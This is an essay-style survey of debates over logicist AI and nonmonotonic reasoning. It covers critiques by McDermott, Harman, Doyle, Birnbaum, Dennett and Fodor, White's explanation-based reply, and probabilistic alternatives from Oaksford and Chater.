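McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, agreed that the inference about the soda cup involves more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. Similarly, he argued that within a model of a situation we do something very like proving that a plan will work, but that we need other kinds of reasoning to judge whether the model fits the world. His example was finding the height of a building by dropping a barometer from it. If the barometer falls for three seconds, *s* = ½*gt*² gives about 44 metres. But we need common sense to choose that formula and to determine which time to read from the watch.

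McCarthy also thought that McDermott was giving up too early. Formal work on nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old, and McCarthy's group had produced two solutions to the shooting problem since McDermott wrote his article. McCarthy argued that to beat the logicists, someone would have to find a much better method that wasn't itself a form of logic. He bet that people who tried to design a general language for common sense would "find themselves reintroducing most of logic". Language models are the most serious challenge to that bet so far, because their builders designed no such language and put no logic into them. However, the models answer some questions about defaults more reliably with the help of a solver.

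McCarthy and Nilsson gave good reasons to keep using logic, but neither maintained that most everyday inference is deduction. On their view, deduction is only part of reasoning, and some other process supplies its premises. A theory of common sense has to describe that process too.

### What follows and what to believe

Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, had already raised a more general objection. He admired the technical work but thought it was motivated by a confusion between questions about proof and questions about knowledge and belief. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman developed a similar distinction between *implication*, which is a relation between sentences, and *inference*, which is something people do when they change their beliefs.

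In Harman's example, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard, she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks and doesn't see one. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, so in classical logic they imply everything, but instead of believing everything, she gives up her belief about what she would see. Logic doesn't require that choice, because she could also restore consistency by deciding that she had overlooked the box. She also shouldn't believe everything that her beliefs imply, because "It is raining" alone implies "it is raining or Paris is in Peru" and infinitely many similar sentences.

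Defaults deal with part of this example. If Mary's expectation about the box is a default, she can drop it without contradicting herself. But in Reiter's logic, a reasoner can withdraw only what she concluded by default. Suppose Mary has recorded as certain that the box is in the cupboard, and then learns that it isn't. Her facts are now inconsistent, and Reiter's definition doesn't determine which one to remove. An extension also contains all the consequences of its members, so it doesn't determine which conclusion she should draw next or which ones are worth the effort.

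Perlis, in *Logic for a Lifetime*, suggests that Minsky may have misdiagnosed the trouble when he blamed monotonicity. Perlis puts more weight on the fact that problems keep developing while common-sense reasoners think about them. Nutter, in *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, argues that nonmonotonic logics lose the distinction between a fully justified conclusion and a reasonable presumption. An airline clerk who tells a customer that there is no flight should know whether the airline has cancelled it or she merely found no record of it.

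A defender can accept these points and give the logics a smaller role. Wheeler and Pereira (2003), in *A Note on Epistemology and Logical Artificial Intelligence*, recommend them as tools for analysing knowledge and inference. A logician can use them to establish which sets of beliefs fit a person's facts and defaults without deciding what that person should think about next.

### Assumptions as choices

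In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Jon Doyle, McDermott's former co-author, drew on Harman's distinction to propose a different theory, in which inferences are actions that a reasoner can judge by their likely results. Most of the conclusions a reasoner could validly draw are a waste of time. Which ones are useful depends on what the reasoner wants, so two agents with the same beliefs may be intelligent or stupid depending on their motives.

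In Doyle's theory, a default is a preference for making a particular assumption. For example, suppose a shop is open nine days in ten and calling to check takes two minutes. If the round trip takes ten minutes, going without calling wastes one minute on average, so it is better to assume the shop is open. If the round trip takes two hours, going without calling wastes 12 minutes on average, so it is better to call. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake wastes more time in the second. The theory also makes sense of the presumption of innocence.

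Doyle argued that a program can easily compute with such preferences, because he separated choosing assumptions from any test of logical consistency. That test made inference uncomputable in the logic he and McDermott had devised.

He noted the connection with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have much to gain and little to lose. The connection also shows a weakness, because a patient may prefer to assume that a lump is harmless just because the thought is comforting, and a theory of good reasoning shouldn't approve of that. One solution is to separate acting on an assumption from believing it, as a juror may vote to acquit while still thinking that the defendant probably did it.

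Doyle wanted to keep the logicist aim of specifying knowledge before writing a program, but extend it from facts to preferences and plans. He admitted that most of the formal concepts then available seemed inadequate for this.

### Can we separate knowledge from its use?

Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, denies that we can fully specify even facts in this way. One of his examples is QA3, a program from the 1960s that solved problems by proving theorems. Cordell Green, who wrote it, tried it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. Whether QA3 found a solution depended on how he had written the axioms. A program may succeed with one set of axioms and fail with another that has the same consequences. Green also proposed sorting the axioms by purpose so that the program wouldn't try useless ones, although sorting them doesn't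 change what follows from them.

Logicists can reply that what follows from a theory is a separate question from how a program finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a programming language, where a logical specification determines which computations a program calls for and engineers can then build a compiler to carry them out. On this view, Green's experience shows that correct axioms aren't enough to make a program work, but not that what follows from the axioms depends on how a program uses them.

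Birnbaum's objection about inconsistency is harder to answer. In the standard semantics of logic, the models of a set of sentences determine what the sentences mean. An inconsistent set has no models, so a single contradiction would make a program's entire store of beliefs meaningless. But people with inconsistent beliefs still mean something by them.

Birnbaum recalls that at a workshop in 1987 McCarthy proposed combining conflicting theories by adding "unless abnormal" to every belief and then minimising abnormality. The combined theory would then have models, but perhaps not the intended ones. The unintended model of the shooting story had been hard to find even though the story has only a few axioms, so Birnbaum doubted that anyone could check a large collection of axioms.

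Birnbaum preferred to define the meaning of a belief by its role in a person's thought, including the inferences the person actually draws from it. By this standard, "prime number" means something different to Birnbaum than to a number theorist. He admitted that he had no theory of meaning that would satisfy a logicist. He advised starting with a rough account of the necessary knowledge, writing a preliminary program, and then improving both together. Bobrow and Stefik gave similar advice, pointing out that textbooks omit much of what experts find obvious and that people discover these gaps by watching a program make mistakes.

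McCarthy conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. Cyc's later history supports the critics of this separation, since its designers kept knowledge apart from reasoning but had to keep adding special reasoners for new applications. We can define what a set of facts implies without knowing how we will use them, but we are unlikely to choose the right facts, or a workable way to express them, without trying them out.

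### Any belief may matter

A reasoner with a well-tested set of facts still has to find the ones that matter. In his essay "Cognitive Wheels" (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still identifying thousands of things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

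Jerry Fodor argued that this *relevance problem* affects all reasoning about what to believe, because any belief may bear on any other. Facts about potatoes usually have no bearing on whether a car will start, but they matter if someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. A reasoner who applies a default therefore can't fix in advance which beliefs to check for exceptions.

Fodor also questioned whether the law of inertia explains how people ignore irrelevant changes. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running. When he switches the refrigerator on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so in this vocabulary a trivial action changes almost everything. The rule that most things stay the same doesn't exclude such a predicate, though no sensible author would use it.

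White (2018), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, examines how Fodor connects relevance with nonmonotonic reasoning. Fodor held that ordinary computation is *local*, meaning that it works on the symbols in front of it and is unaffected by symbols added elsewhere. Reasoning of this kind is monotonic. But people reason nonmonotonically when they look for the best explanation or revise their beliefs, so Fodor concluded that such reasoning depends on everything they believe. White thinks that theories which minimise change are probably open to this criticism. These theories are also sensitive to vocabulary, because choosing different basic predicates can alter which history counts as having the least change.

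White's reply uses a nonmonotonic theory by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner. Its rules have the form φ ▷ ψ, which White reads as "φ explains ψ". To test a possible history, we

1. find every rule φ ▷ ψ whose φ is true in that history;
2. collect the ψ of each of those rules;
3. accept the history if it is the only one in which everything we collected is true.

In effect, every fact needs an explanation. If *f*₁ means that a fact holds at time 1, and *f*₂ means that it holds at time 2, the rule for persistence is *f*₁ ∧ *f*₂ ▷ *f*₂. Under this rule, a fact that holds at both times needs no further explanation at time 2.

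In the shooting story, this rule explains why the gun is still loaded after the wait. In the unintended history, the gun is no longer loaded, and no rule explains the change. The sentences we collect therefore leave open whether the gun is loaded after the wait. Another history satisfies them equally well, so the unintended one fails the test.

White proves that inference is monotonic as long as the rules stay fixed. New rules can overturn only some conclusions. Suppose that a shot from a loaded gun is the only listed explanation for Fred's death. If we add poison as another possible explanation, a shot can still explain his death, but we can no longer infer from his death that someone shot him, because that inference assumed the list was complete.

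If White is right, Fodor was wrong to infer that nonmonotonic reasoning must depend on everything a person believes. But Dennett's robots still have a problem, because somebody has to choose the rules. The system can explain a car's failure by a potato in the exhaust pipe only if that person included a rule about blocked exhausts.

### Would probability do better?

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in "Against Logicist Cognitive Science" (1991) that the computing problem also counts against logic as an account of human reasoning. If people reasoned with a nonmonotonic logic, they would have to check each default against everything else they believe, which would be far too slow. Yet people draw default conclusions in a moment. The conclusions of such a logic would also often be too weak to be useful. In the shooting story, for example, people expect Fred to die, but the logic does not reach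 that conclusion.

*Two Projects for Understanding the Mind*, a later contribution to the debate, rejects the claim that AI researchers studied simple, well-defined problems only because these were manageable. That claim is part of one possible reply, which also holds that the researchers' difficulties reveal little about the mind.

Oaksford and Chater preferred a probabilistic theory, but computing with probabilities is also hard. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion entries. A *Bayesian network* needs fewer because it records only how each answer depends on the answers that directly affect it. If each depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later proved that approximate inference can be NP-hard too.

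Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, try to explain why human thought is well adapted to people's goals and surroundings. Such a theory can use probability to identify good answers without claiming that people carry out the full calculation, since they may rely on shortcuts that usually give similar results. That defence is reasonable, but logicists can make it too, as Moore did when he described autoepistemic logic as an ideal that real agents only approach. Intractability is therefore not a good reason to prefer probability to logic.

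The argument about weak conclusions gives probability more of an advantage, though not an automatic one. Suppose that 90 per cent of Quakers and 20 per cent of Republicans are pacifists. From these figures alone, the chance that a Republican Quaker is a pacifist could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. We need further assumptions to get a definite answer. If half of all people are pacifists, and if being a Quaker is independent of being a Republican both among pacifists and among everyone else, the chance is about 69 per cent. Getting an answer from the two defaults also requires an addition, a ranking of one above the other. But we can test the probabilistic assumptions by counting Republican Quakers, and it is less clear how to test a ranking.

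The relevance problem is equally serious for both approaches. Someone building a Bayesian network has to choose its variables, and if she leaves out the exhaust pipe, no calculation will reveal the potato in it. She also has to test whether she has chosen well, as Birnbaum recommended, and the laws of probability don't determine which question to consider next. Nilsson said in defence of logic that any approach that describes the world in sentences has to decide what to describe. This is a good answer to someone proposing another explicit theory, but not to someone proposing to learn from examples without writing such descriptions.

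Other objections count mainly against the logics. A theory based on probability doesn't require most inference to be deduction, and it can represent a conflict between two pieces of evidence without favoring one or drawing no conclusion. Birnbaum's complaint that one contradiction deprives every belief of meaning depends on the standard semantics of logic, and Dung's argument systems already avoid some of the practical damage by containing conflicts. Better formalisms can meet these objections, but a person or a learning process must still supply the relevant considerations.
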